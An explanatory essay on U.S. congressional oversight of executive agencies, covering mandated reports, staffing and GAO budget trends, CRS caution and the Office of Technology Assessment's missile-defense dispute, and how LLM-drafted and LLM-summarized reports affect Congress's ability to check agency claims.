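# Congressional oversight when agencies write reports with AI and Congress reads them with AI

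## How Congress checks agencies, and where AI enters the chain

Congressional oversight is the U.S. Congress's review of how executive agencies carry out the law and spend public money. Officials at departments such as Defense and Veterans Affairs know far more about their work than the legislators who order and fund it, so Congress requires agencies to send it thousands of reports, notices and studies each year. Some agencies have begun to draft these documents with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that write and summarize text, and some congressional staff use LLMs to get through the documents Congress receives.

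### Purposes and tools

The Supreme Court has held that Congress's power to make laws implies a power of oversight, which the Constitution does not expressly grant. Congress made oversight a statutory duty in the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946. That act requires standing committees, which are permanent and each handle a field such as agriculture or the armed forces, to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies in their field. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), it also directs them to study the pertinent reports and data that agencies submit.

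The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) groups the purposes of oversight into three categories. Programmatic purposes include finding waste, judging whether programs work and making sure that agencies follow the intent of the law. Institutional purposes include checking the power of the executive branch and informing the public. Political purposes include generating good publicity for lawmakers and defending programs they favor. A member can get a politically useful exchange out of a hearing even if no one has established whether the agency's figures are right.

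Committee members question agency officials at hearings, usually in public. If an agency refuses to cooperate, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Through appropriations, the annual laws that fund much of the government, Congress reviews agency spending in detail and can cut it, raise it or attach conditions. The Congressional Research Service ranks this among the most effective forms of oversight. Agencies must also send any report that a law or a committee requires, known as a mandated report. Inspectors general, watchdog officials whom Congress has placed inside the agencies, conduct audits and investigations.

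Three nonpartisan support agencies also work for Congress. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from members and committees and writes policy and legal analysis for them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and evaluates federal programs and investigates how agencies run them. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares budget and economic projections and estimates what proposed laws would cost.

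### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) divides oversight into two kinds. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative to find and discourage violations of its goals, as appropriations subcommittees do in their yearly budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and it steps in when someone reports a problem. In 2014, for instance, news outlets and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported long waits at some veterans' health facilities and the deaths of patients on the waiting lists. Members of both parties then opened investigations, and Congress passed legislation.

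Patrols use up staff time, and much of what they examine is in order. Alarms take little effort from Congress, but they depend on an outsider who has noticed the problem and has a reason to speak. Many patients and families could see the queue at a veterans' hospital, while far fewer people outside the Pentagon can see a weapons program falling behind schedule.

Mandated reports are hard to classify in this scheme. Reading them every year resembles a patrol, but the information comes from the agency under inspection. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, define a patrol as legislators finding out the facts directly. They count anything legislators learn from an informed party, including the agency itself, as a fire alarm. Each source has a weakness: direct monitoring takes time, the agency may be reluctant to reveal what it knows, and an outside group may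 slant its account for its own ends. Lupia and McCubbins argue that if legislators cannot tell helpful agency actions from harmful ones by any of these routes, delegating power to an agency amounts to giving it away. They thought Congress could usually avoid that outcome by giving informants good reason to be truthful.

### One report, from record to decision

Agencies send Congress many reports, and nobody has a full count. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) found over 3,000 reporting requirements in the laws of a single two-year Congress, the 115th (2017 to 2019), not counting requests in committee documents. These requirements call for notices of actions, descriptions of past activity, plans or studies, and many recur with no end date. The Defense Department's mandated reports rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO data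 cited in Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026).

To illustrate the usual process, suppose a law requires the Defense Department to report each year on a new missile. The program's files include a log of a failed flight test and the contractor's latest schedule, which puts delivery fourteen months late. These files, the contracts, and the events themselves are the underlying record. The program office uses the files to write a forty-page draft, senior officials clear it, and the department sends it to Congress. A committee aide summarizes the report in one page. A member then uses that page to question the program's manager, or a subcommittee uses it to set next year's funding.

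| Step | What AI can do | Who could still catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying record | Search and sort the files | Engineers, auditors and inspectors general with access to the files |
| Agency draft | Write the report from the files | Program staff who know the missile |
| Official clearance | Condense the draft for a busy official | The official who signs |
| Delivery | Nothing of consequence | Outside readers, once the report is public |
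| Staff summary | Read the report and write the summary | An aide who opens the report, for errors in the summary only |
| Question or funding decision | Suggest questions | A member or witness who knows the program from another source |

The second and fifth rows matter most. A Pentagon official has described AI cutting one such drafting job from 200 staff hours to five, and congressional staff already put documents into chatbots.

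Delivering a report to Congress is mostly a matter of routing. An agency may send a report straight to a committee if the law names one. A report owed to Congress as a whole goes to both chambers. In the House, as Marchsteiner explains in *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?* (2021), it arrives on paper at the Speaker's office, with a cover letter bearing an original signature. The Parliamentarian's office stamps the date on it and decides which committee should have it. The Clerk's office publishes a short notice of the sender, title, date and committee in the *Congressional Record*, the official journal of proceedings, and passes the report on. The Senate has a similar route through the Vice President's office. None of these offices is responsible for checking the contents, and the parliamentarians and clerks keep no copies. The signature establishes who answers for the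 report, but not whether that person compared any of it with the agency's files.

Publication adds a later chance to catch mistakes. According to *Congressionally Mandated Reports*, a guide from the Government Publishing Office (GPO), agencies must also send GPO their reports between 30 and 60 days after Congress receives them, for posting on the public site GovInfo, with limited exceptions. A contractor's rival or a retired engineer can then read the missile report and point out errors, though perhaps after the hearing.

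### How a language model drafts and summarizes

Developers train an LLM on a very large body of text until it can predict which small piece of text is likely to come next in any passage. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers makes it follow instructions. To draft the missile report, an official gives the model the missile program's files, an instruction, and perhaps last year's report as a pattern. The model computes the next piece of text, adds it to this material, and repeats the process until the report is complete. It writes a summary in the same way, starting from the forty pages and the request for a one-page summary.

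The documents in the passage strongly influence each step, so a good model usually stays close to them. But the basic process has no separate stage for looking up and confirming each finished sentence. An office can add one, for example by having a second model compare the draft with its sources, though the comparison covers only the documents the office supplies.

Two kinds of error matter for oversight. An omission is an important point in the source that a report or summary leaves out. For example, the missile report might mention the fourteen-month delay only once, in a table on page 31, and the one-page summary might correctly cover the budget, the number of missiles on order and the contractor's new factory but leave out the delay. A fabrication is a statement or citation that an AI system makes up, such as a summary's description of a successful flight test in March that appears in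 neither the report nor the files. An aide who looks for the March test in the report will not find it and may grow suspicious, but nothing in the summary would prompt the aide to look for the delay.

The delay can also drop out one step earlier, when the agency drafts the report. A model may miss the schedule, or an official may prefer to leave the delay out. Either way, even a flawless summary will omit it, and an aide who reads all forty pages won't find it.

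### Two hypotheses

AI may let a small congressional staff once again read everything it receives. *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a First Branch Forecast newsletter article on Congress's research arm, describes the severe time pressure on congressional aides. At little cost, an LLM can read each report that reaches a committee, compare it with last year's, list missed deadlines and propose questions. In an opening statement, Bryan Steil, chairman of the Committee on House Administration, cited a tool that one member's staff had built to summarize new bills and suggest floor strategy for less than a dollar a run. He called it early proof that AI can help members carry out more effective oversight. The example supports him only in part, because an aide can check a bill summary by opening the bill, but the accuracy of an agency's report depends on events outside the document.

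The rival hypothesis is that AI both drafts and reads the reports, and no person compares their claims with the underlying record. Hearings would continue and the paperwork would look better, but neither the agency nor Congress would catch the errors. Busy aides seldom had the means to compare a hand-written report with test logs either, so the hypothesis is stronger for agencies than for Congress. Somebody who spent 200 hours assembling the missile report had to open the files, and might have paused to question the schedule. The Congressional Research Service notes that reporting requirements may promote self-evaluation by the agency. An agency that gives the drafting to software could lose some of that benefit even if every sentence is accurate.

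The First Branch Forecast article takes a position between the two. It welcomes AI as a way to free CRS analysts for harder work, but warns against putting a "black box" that can hallucinate (fabricate information) at the center of congressional research. It recommends that experts review the system's output.

### Reading capacity and checking capacity

Both hypotheses could be true of the same committee because they concern different abilities. Reading capacity is the ability to get through the documents Congress receives, while checking capacity is the ability to find out whether those documents are true and complete.

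Lupia and McCubbins define learning as changing a belief according to Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose an aide thinks the missile is equally likely to be on schedule or late, then reads in the report that it is on schedule. Suppose also that the department always reports a missile as on schedule when it is, and does so in eight of ten cases when it is late. The revised probability that the missile is on schedule is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56 percent. Reading the report faster or summarizing it better would not change that figure. If auditors regularly went through program files, and the department therefore reported a late missile as on schedule in only one case of ten, the same report would raise the probability to about 91 percent. Audits of some programs would thus make reports on others more believable, which is the deterrent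 effect of a police patrol.

Lupia and McCubbins treat a false statement as a lie, which requires an opportunity and a motive, so a legislator can judge a report by asking what its author stood to gain. This method can fail when an agency writes the report with an LLM, which may make up a flight test that serves nobody's interest. A program office that wants its report to be accurate can send this false result to Congress by mistake, and knowing the office's motives will not help an aide spot it.

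Checking an agency's report takes more than reading it. The Congressional Research Service's conditions for effective oversight include experienced staff with investigative skills and the capacity to identify and obtain information from agencies. AI may well help with the first, since a model that has the test logs can compare them with the report far faster than an aide can. The second depends on law and politics. In what historians generally regard as the first congressional investigation, a House committee looked into the 1791 defeat of General Arthur St. Clair's troops by a coalition of American Indian tribes and asked the administration for documents and testimony. President Washington handed over the documents, but he concluded that a president should refuse papers whose disclosure would injure the public. This was an early form of the executive privilege that can still keep records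 of presidential deliberations from a committee.

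## What staffing counts and statistical studies show about oversight capacity

Oversight capacity means the people, expertise, time, data and legal access that Congress has for oversight. People are the easiest of these to count. *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, testimony that Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, gave a House subcommittee in December 2025, includes two widely repeated figures. It puts committee staff at roughly 40 percent below its 1980 level, and the combined staff of CRS, GAO and CBO at 45 percent below that of the mid-1970s. The first figure is about right for the House alone. The second probably overstates the decline by a few percentage points, and it describes the agencies as they were in 2015.

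### Tracing the two figures

Noveck cites CRS's counts of House committee staff. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, compiled separate counts for both chambers, mostly from their payroll and spending records. According to its *Congressional Staff and Operating Expenses* (2019), House committees employed 1,917 people in 1980 and 1,110 in 2015, a fall of 42 percent. Senate committees lost a quarter of their staff over the same years, and the two chambers' committees together lost 36 percent.

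Some of the lost House jobs had little to do with oversight. The committee that manages the chamber's internal affairs had 270 employees in 1995 and 33 in 1996. The drop was so abrupt that the House probably moved a whole function elsewhere. Excluding that committee, House committee staff fell by about a third between 1981 and 2015. The losses were uneven. Energy and Commerce went from 151 employees to 83 over that period. Armed Services, which would receive the missile report, had 49 in 1981, 78 in 1994 and 57 in 2015. The committee with the broadest oversight duties, now called Oversight and Government Reform, had 84 in 1981 and 87 in 2015.

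The 45 percent figure is less reliable. Noveck cites a 2017 article on the website LegBranch.org for it, and Brookings' *Vital Stats*, a commentary on the institution's own tables, gives the same number for 1975 to 2015. But the commentary also reports that GAO went from 4,905 employees to 2,989, a fall of 39 percent, while CRS and CBO stayed relatively unchanged. GAO is by far the largest of the three agencies, so their combined loss could not have reached 45 percent. Brookings' own counts show the three together shrinking by 40 percent between 1979 and 2015.

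| Staff | About 1980 | 1994 | After the 1995 cuts | 2015 | Change since about 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 1,917 (1980) | 2,046 | 1,246 (1995) | 1,110 | −42% |
| Senate committees | 1,191 (1980) | 958 | 732 (1995) | 888 | −25% |
| GAO | 5,303 (1979) | 4,572 | 3,341 (1997) | 2,989 | −44% |
| CRS | 847 (1979) | 835 | 726 (1997) | 609 | −28% |
| CBO | 204 (1979) | 218 | 232 (1997) | 235 | +15% |

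The 45 percent figure describes the agencies of more than a decade ago. The staffing tables in Brookings's *Vital Statistics on Congress* (Reynolds and Ward 2026) still ended in 2015 or 2016 after the April update. GAO had 3,556 full-time-equivalent positions in fiscal 2025, roughly a fifth more than its 2015 headcount, although the two measures are not quite the same.

### The cuts of 1995

Most of the fall in House committee staff came in one year. Republicans won the House in the 1994 elections after pledging to cut committee staff by a third, and under the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, committee staff fell from 2,046 to 1,246. Congress also closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), its 143-person technology analysis agency, and shrank GAO and CRS. First Branch Forecast puts the staff cut at those two agencies at more than 20 percent. The yearly counts in Brookings' *Staffs of Congressional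 Support Agencies, FY1946* (2017) support this for GAO, which lost 27 percent of its staff between 1994 and 1997, while CRS lost 13 percent.

Staff grew in other parts of Congress. House leaders had 132 staff in 1993 and 201 in 2015, which fits First Branch Forecast's view that the Gingrich cuts moved expertise and power from the committees to the leadership. Members also placed more of their personal staff in district offices, which held 35 percent of House members' staff in 1979 and 47 percent in 2016. The Congressional Research Service (2015) found that senators' personal staffs grew by 24 percent between 1987 and 2014. The number in state offices rose from 935 to 1,731, while the number in Washington stayed flat. A total for "congressional staff" therefore doesn't show the shift away from the people most likely to read an agency's report.

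### GAO's budget in 2026

GAO's contribution to checking capacity is larger than its share of the headcount, because its auditors go into agencies' files. In April 2026 its acting head, Orice Williams Brown, asked a Senate subcommittee for $860 million for fiscal 2027, 5.9 percent more than the year before. She expected that sum to support 3,210 positions, 4.2 percent fewer than in fiscal 2026 and 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024 (Brown 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*).

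A larger appropriation would support fewer staff partly because GAO's appropriation had stayed flat since fiscal 2024 while salaries, health benefits and other costs rose. GAO also expects its income from other sources, such as audit fees and one-time funds for particular audits, to drop from $91 million to $50 million. Its total budget would therefore grow by about $7 million, less than 1 percent.

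In 2025 a House subcommittee voted to cut the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) budget by 48 percent, to $415 million, as MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget* reported, but Congress kept it at $811.9 million. On May 20, 2026, the Republican majority on the House Appropriations Committee approved a fiscal 2027 bill that would cut GAO's budget by a quarter, to $611.9 million, in a party-line vote of 34 to 28. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated in *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* that GAO would have to shed 1,000 employees, nearly a third of its workforce. The bill's manager, David Valadao, said it reduced unnecessary spending and refocused on core responsibilities. Adriano Espaillat, the senior Democrat on Valadao's subcommittee, called it "giving away our oversight authority", according to Roll Call.

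A 1974 law lets the head of GAO sue when a president withholds money that Congress has appropriated, a practice called impoundment. GAO has filed one such suit, against President Ford. The House bill would also have barred any more unless Congress specifically authorized them.

By December the House committee that proposed the cut no longer backed it. Senate Republicans published a draft in November that gave GAO $860 million and left out the limit on lawsuits (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). On December 8 the leaders of both parties on the House Appropriations Committee released a year-end bill with full-year funding for the legislative branch. It included $861 million for GAO, about $250 million more than the May version (Nehls, 2026, *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR*). The bill had not passed that evening. According to *House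 Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* (Smith, 2026), the House might vote the next day, the Senate wanted a much broader package, and existing funding would run out on December 11. The year-end bill did not include the roughly $5 million that the Library of Congress, CRS's parent institution, had requested for an in-house AI platform to assist CRS.

### More reports to read

The number of reports Congress requires from the Defense Department has grown much faster than the staff who read them. GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) counts 513 new reporting requirements in fiscal 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal 2020. The House Armed Services Committee had 55 employees in 2000 and 57 in 2015. If it was still about that size in 2020, the load rose from about 9 new requirements per employee to 25. Other committees share the reading, so the ratio is a better guide to the trend than to any employee's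 actual workload.

GAO reviewed how the department handled these requirements, using internal guidance, reform plans and interviews with officials. The office in charge took as long as three to six months to identify what Congress had asked for and assign it, and it sometimes assigned a report to the wrong part of the department. Officials elsewhere tracked the same requirements in their own systems, and the department delivered most reports on paper. It had little data on how long any step took, so nobody could tell which steps took the most time.

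An AI tool that drafts a report from files in an afternoon does not shorten the months that pass before anyone is assigned to write it. GAO recommended that the department consult the offices that write the reports and that it set measurable goals for the process. The department agreed with both recommendations in 2022, but GAO still listed them as open in 2026.

### Studies that link capacity to behavior

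Oversight may be weaker when Congress has fewer staff and receives more reports, but the counts alone do not prove it. A committee might lose its least useful people first, or stop reading reports that never mattered. Political scientists have tried several ways to measure how staffing and reporting loads affect oversight.

*Congress Overwhelmed* (2020), edited by Timothy LaPira, Lee Drutman and Kevin Kosar, draws on a 2017 survey of congressional staff in Washington about their backgrounds, work and career plans. Staff were typically young, had only a few years' experience in Congress, and often expected to leave soon. The editors conclude that Congress lacks the experienced people it needs to absorb information and to question outsiders who know more. The survey is good evidence about working conditions but weaker evidence about oversight, because it did not measure what agencies got away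 with, and staff who chose to answer may differ from those who did not.

In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower argued that presidents' use of executive orders depends on whether Congress has the means to resist them. A president whose opponents control Congress has trouble passing laws, and so has a reason to issue orders instead. Those opponents have a reason to respond by cutting funds, holding hearings or passing laws against the orders. If Congress lacks the means to do this, presidents should issue more orders when the other party controls it than when their own party does, and if it has the means, they should issue fewer.

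They tested this on executive orders from 1905 to 2013. Until the 1940s, when Congress reorganized its committees and began to build a professional staff, presidents issued more orders when they faced an opposing Congress. Afterwards they issued fewer. The capacity argument predicts this reversal, while a theory based on party conflict alone does not.

Much else changed in the 1940s, including the size of the government and the procedures agencies had to follow, so comparing the years before and after cannot isolate the effect of staff. Bolton and Thrower's *Checks in the Balance* (2022) partly addresses this problem by also comparing state legislatures, whose resources differ widely in the same years. The scale of the contrast is a bigger problem for the present debate. House committees had 122 employees in 1935 and 1,110 in 2015. The study shows that a Congress with a professional staff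 restrains presidents better than one with almost none, but not how much restraint is lost when staff falls from 1,900 to 1,100.

Kenneth Lowande's *Who Polices the Administrative State?* (2018) examines the routine contacts that make up much of oversight, using 16 agencies' logs of letters and inquiries from individual legislators. It tests whether ideological disagreement affects these contacts by comparing them before and after the 2009 change from President Bush to President Obama. That change moved the agencies' leadership to the left while many of the same legislators stayed in office, so any effect of disagreement should appear as a change in who wrote to the agencies.

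Lowande found that ideological disagreement with an agency had almost no effect on how often legislators contacted it. They wrote mainly to agencies that their committees handled or that affected local interests in their districts. This supports the idea that Congress learns about agencies through its committees. But a committee seat brings expert staff, a flow of information and a political reason to care, and the correspondence logs cannot separate the effects of these.

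### The case for incentives and party control

Many scholars think capacity matters less than Congress's willingness to use it. The main evidence is *Investigating the President* (2016), for which Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler assembled a record of congressional investigations of the executive branch from 1898 to 2014. House committees investigated far more when the president belonged to the other party, especially when the parties were far apart. The pattern was weaker in the Senate. Kriner and Schickler also found that investigations hurt presidents, with twenty additional days of hearings in a month associated with a drop of roughly two and a half points in the president's approval rating. A majority therefore has equally strong reasons to investigate a president of the other party and to avoid investigating its own.

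If they are right, giving an aide better tools to read the missile report will do little in a year when the committee's chair does not want to embarrass the Pentagon. Staffing counts offer some support for the idea that committees add staff after they have a political motive to investigate. The House's main oversight committee grew from 75 employees in 1995, the first year of a Republican House under President Clinton, to 161 in 1998, the year of his impeachment, while the House kept staffing low on its other committees. By 2003, with a Republican in the White House, it was down to 96. Something similar may be happening in December 2026, a month before Democrats take control of the House. The year-end bill sets aside nearly $320 million for House committees, compared with $216 million in the version that Republicans wrote in the spring. Nehls suggests that part of the Appropriations Committee's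 increase may pay for the investigations its incoming Democratic chair has discussed.

Those who emphasize capacity can reasonably reply that hearing days measure effort and are a poor guide to what it uncovered. A chair can spend twenty days of hearings on accusations and never obtain an agency's test logs. Political motive also seems to matter less in reviewing mandated reports. Few members gain votes by noticing that a table contradicts a report's summary, and Lowande's study of letters suggests that committee position matters more than ideology in such low-visibility work. Bolton and Thrower found that party conflict restrained presidents only when Congress also had the capacity to act.

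Both accounts can be true if motive determines which agencies Congress investigates and capacity determines whether it can prove anything. The available studies cannot show how much each matters. The clearest natural experiment, the 1995 staff cut, is of little help because party control of the House changed at the same time. The studies also don't cover AI. They measured professional staff, committee positions and party control, and an AI summary may not do what an experienced employee did.

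### What headcounts leave out at CRS

In a headcount, an aide in their first job counts the same as a specialist with twenty years of experience. A headcount also leaves out what managers allow specialists to write. Both limits matter at CRS, the agency whose work most resembles what an LLM produces.

The 1970 law that created CRS in its present form authorized it to hire specialists who would judge whether proposals were advisable and project their results. According to First Branch Forecast, its managers grew cautious after the threats of the 1990s, and in 2004 they issued a memorandum directing staff to be "neutral" when speaking in public. The memorandum did not define the term well, and staff took it as an order to "take no positions and reach no conclusions". Some later incidents reinforced that reading. In 2006 an analyst accurately described a report on whistleblower protections to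 a journalist, a committee chair objected, and the analyst ended up in another part of the Library of Congress. In 2012 CRS withdrew a report on tax policy after some members disliked its findings, then reissued it with softer language but the same conclusions.

Kosar, who worked at CRS before coediting *Congress Overwhelmed*, recalled that for a time managers told analysts not to end a report with a section called "conclusion". In 2019 the president of the CRS employees' union testified that analysts were censoring themselves, and that reviewers sometimes told them to report only what others had said. An LLM can now write that kind of report in minutes, but Congress has a harder time replacing an expert who will tell a committee that an agency's schedule is not believable.

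Most of this evidence comes from former staff, the union and First Branch Forecast, a newsletter that campaigns for a stronger Congress and calls its own knowledge of CRS's present condition anecdotal. CRS has also changed its director since the worst of the complaints, in 2023. Still, the incentive argument fits these episodes better than a staff shortage does. Members punished unwelcome conclusions, and managers responded by producing fewer of them. Hiring more analysts under the same rules would have produced more pages but not much more judgment.

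No one knows how much of CRS's work congressional staff use. In fiscal 2024, CRS answered 75,000 requests from congressional offices and published about 1,000 new reports and 6,500 bill summaries, totals that have changed little in a decade. Researchers have rarely been able to watch congressional aides at work, and Congress discourages its staff from answering surveys. The British Parliament's science office did a study of this kind in 2017, with 157 participants. Without a similar study of Congress, CRS cannot tell whether aides who read AI summaries instead of its reports would otherwise have read the experts' full analysis.

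## What the Office of Technology Assessment did, and what its closure showed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and closed it in 1995. Its specialists independently assessed what a technology would do, so that Congress did not have to rely on the agency promoting it. OTA's dispute with the Pentagon over space weapons shows what an office like this can add to an agency's own account, and how hard such an office is to protect.

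### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often took expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money if Congress approved it. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *The Office of Technology Assessment* notes that the chairman of the House science committee said the same year that members had to take a great deal on faith. In the 1972 debate Representative Chuck Mosher called Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by agency experts. He wanted advisers who would help members ask agency witnesses sharper questions. Opponents replied that CRS or GAO could do the job, perhaps for less money.

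The 1972 law required OTA to give Congress "early indications" of the probable benefits and harms of applying a technology. Agencies had to supply the information OTA requested, but OTA could not run its own laboratories or test facilities. Its purpose was wider than oversight, and many of its studies, on energy, health care or the environment, were meant to help Congress write laws.

### The board

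A Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed OTA. The chair alternated between the House and Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed the director to a term of up to six years and decided which major studies went ahead.

A committee chair could request a study alone, on behalf of the senior minority member, or on behalf of a majority of the committee. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the chair and the senior minority member made most requests together. Those studies had sponsors in both parties before anyone knew their findings.

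The board could also issue subpoenas by majority vote, but it never did. Statecraft's interview on OTA's history, *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, notes that by the 1980s many board members also chaired standing committees. Those members had other ways to press an agency for documents.

### How OTA made an assessment

The fullest account of the process comes from a critic. Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, listed 15 stages, which reduce to five main steps:

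1. A committee asked for a study, often after OTA's staff had suggested it. The board usually approved the proposal quickly, because aides had settled any differences beforehand.
2. OTA assigned a small team from its own staff, typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. Outside experts did large parts of the work under contract.
3. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labor and consumers, usually met three times to criticize the work.
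4. As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers, among them the agencies concerned, commented on the draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, and the director received a memo on the major ones and OTA's answers.
5. The director and then the board approved the report, and OTA released it to Congress, the press and the public.

Nearly 5,000 outsiders served on panels or took part in workshops each year, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*, but OTA kept full responsibility for the conclusions.

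The finished report set out policy options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later defended this practice, arguing that members often want a trustworthy list of options with their pros and cons so that they can make up their own minds. OTA was still free to state technical conclusions, and those could be as unwelcome as any recommendation.

According to Warner, OTA produced 15 to 20 full assessments a year, which took one to two years each, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000 on average. Its lifetime total of about 750 publications also includes background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings.

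The office's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. Many accounts give $22 million for 1995 because they leave out a $0.7 million cut made during the year. Congress capped the staff at 143 from fiscal 1985 onward. Figures of around 200 for the 1990s probably include temporary staff or contractors.

### The dispute over missile defense

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research toward a defense that would eliminate the threat of nuclear missiles. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". OTA hired Ashton Carter, an MIT physicist who had previously worked at OTA, to examine the idea.

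Carter was writing a background paper, a smaller product that did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without asking the board. Two senators, one from each party, asked OTA to release the paper before a hearing in April 1984. Board members received it one day before it became public.

Carter (1984) wrote *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* with full access to classified information. The paper examined weapons, such as lasers, that would destroy a missile while its engines were still burning, when it gives off a great deal of heat and still carries all its warheads. The American MX missile burned for three minutes and finished at an altitude of 200 kilometers. But studies done for the Defense Department showed that a missile of about the same size, carrying 25 percent less payload, could finish in under a minute at 80 to 90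 kilometers. Some beam weapons could not reach that far into the atmosphere, and all of them would have less time to fire.

The Soviet Union could therefore weaken a very expensive defense by redesigning its rockets. It could also attack the satellites, or deliver nuclear weapons by bomber and cruise missile. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defense was "so remote" that it should not be the basis for public expectations or national policy. He called the wisdom of a partial defense controversial and set out the arguments on both sides.

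On June 4, 1984, the deputy secretary of defense, William Taft, asked OTA's director, John Gibbons, to withdraw the paper. The Pentagon cited "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Technical critiques came from a study team in the missile defense program's own office, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and from the physicist Robert Jastrow with two colleagues. Warner considered them damning but did not say which of Carter's calculations they overturned.

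The dispute was partly over the purpose of the defense. Reagan had spoken of eliminating the threat, while his science adviser had said that a defense need not be perfect to convince an enemy that an attack would fail. Carter's best-known conclusion applied only to Reagan's goal. He also wrote that the program's goal remained unclear, which left no standard for judging its progress.

OTA also faced a security complaint. An Army official had warned Carter and his OTA supervisor that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to two other offices, and OTA published it without formal clearance from either office. Carter maintained that the important physics was well known and that he could give an adequate picture without classified details. A Defense Department inquiry found no one at the Pentagon deliberately at fault. The FBI said it could not investigate without a request from the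 board or one of the agencies involved.

Gibbons asked three experts to read the paper and the Pentagon's critiques: Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate whose research led to the laser; William Perry, a former undersecretary of defense; and Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general. All three praised the paper and advised Gibbons by telephone to let it stand, and he did. Warner dismissed them as unsympathetic to missile defense, though he offered evidence only for Townes. A stronger objection is that Carter's acknowledgments thank Kent for help with the research. OTA also chose the reviewers itself, so although they were well qualified, the review was not fully independent.

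OTA's board had ordered a formal assessment of the subject a month before the paper came out, and OTA published it in 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*, the assessment warned that missile defenses could give each side a strong incentive to build more offensive missiles.

After almost two more years of study, OTA concluded in 1988 that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported. One reason was that programmers probably could not produce the necessary software in the foreseeable future. The same month, a Pentagon advisory panel recommended starting with ground-based rockets instead of hundreds of weapons in space and on the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The panel favored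 the rockets because they would be quicker and easier to deploy, so its advice does not confirm OTA's findings, but it does show that the Pentagon's own advisers had doubts about the original plan.

OTA won the dispute over withdrawal, but afterward it worked with the Pentagon on a standard clearance procedure for documents that used sensitive Pentagon material. The 1988 study went to the Pentagon for security clearance before publication, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure*. This clearance gave the agency under criticism some control over what Congress could publish and when. Despite the legal duty to supply information, the CIA refused OTA material for a missile defense study, according to an internal CIA memo, *Requests from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for Briefing and Publications*. The CIA had apparently let OTA staff read such material for a study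 in 1980.

Even an accurate summary of the Pentagon's report on the program would have given Congress only the Pentagon's view of its prospects. Carter used evidence from outside any such report, including studies the Pentagon had paid for but had little reason to publicize. An LLM with the same studies could probably find the figure for the faster-burning rocket in minutes, but Congress would still need someone who knew which studies to look for and an institution willing to publish a conclusion the Pentagon disliked.

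### The arguments for closing OTA

In March 1984, while OTA's board was discussing the formal missile defense study, its vice chairman, Senator Ted Stevens, worried that such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA. In 1995 the new Republican majority stopped OTA's funding. The Congressional Research Service thinks that accumulated criticisms, including the missile dispute, probably helped prepare the way. But the immediate cause was a pledge to shrink Congress's own staff. OTA's critics had four main arguments.

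Cost was the simplest reason for closing OTA, but the closure saved little. OTA's last full budget was about $33 million in 2019 dollars. GAO received $589 million in 2019, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*.

Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, said OTA had done a good job but that CRS, GAO, the National Academy of Sciences or private firms could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO employed auditors rather than scientists, that CRS was busy with members' requests, and that both agencies were likely to face cuts themselves, which they did. Amo Houghton, a House Republican, proposed moving OTA's work to CRS on a budget of $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the two agencies worked too differently and that a merger would harm CRS, and the final law left the transfer out.

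The complaint that OTA was slow had more substance. A study that took 18 months or longer could arrive after Congress had voted, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said this happened too often. OTA's defenders pointed to its briefings, testimony and shorter papers. But OTA got the missile paper out in time for a hearing by using a format that skipped the board, which shows the difficulty with faster work.

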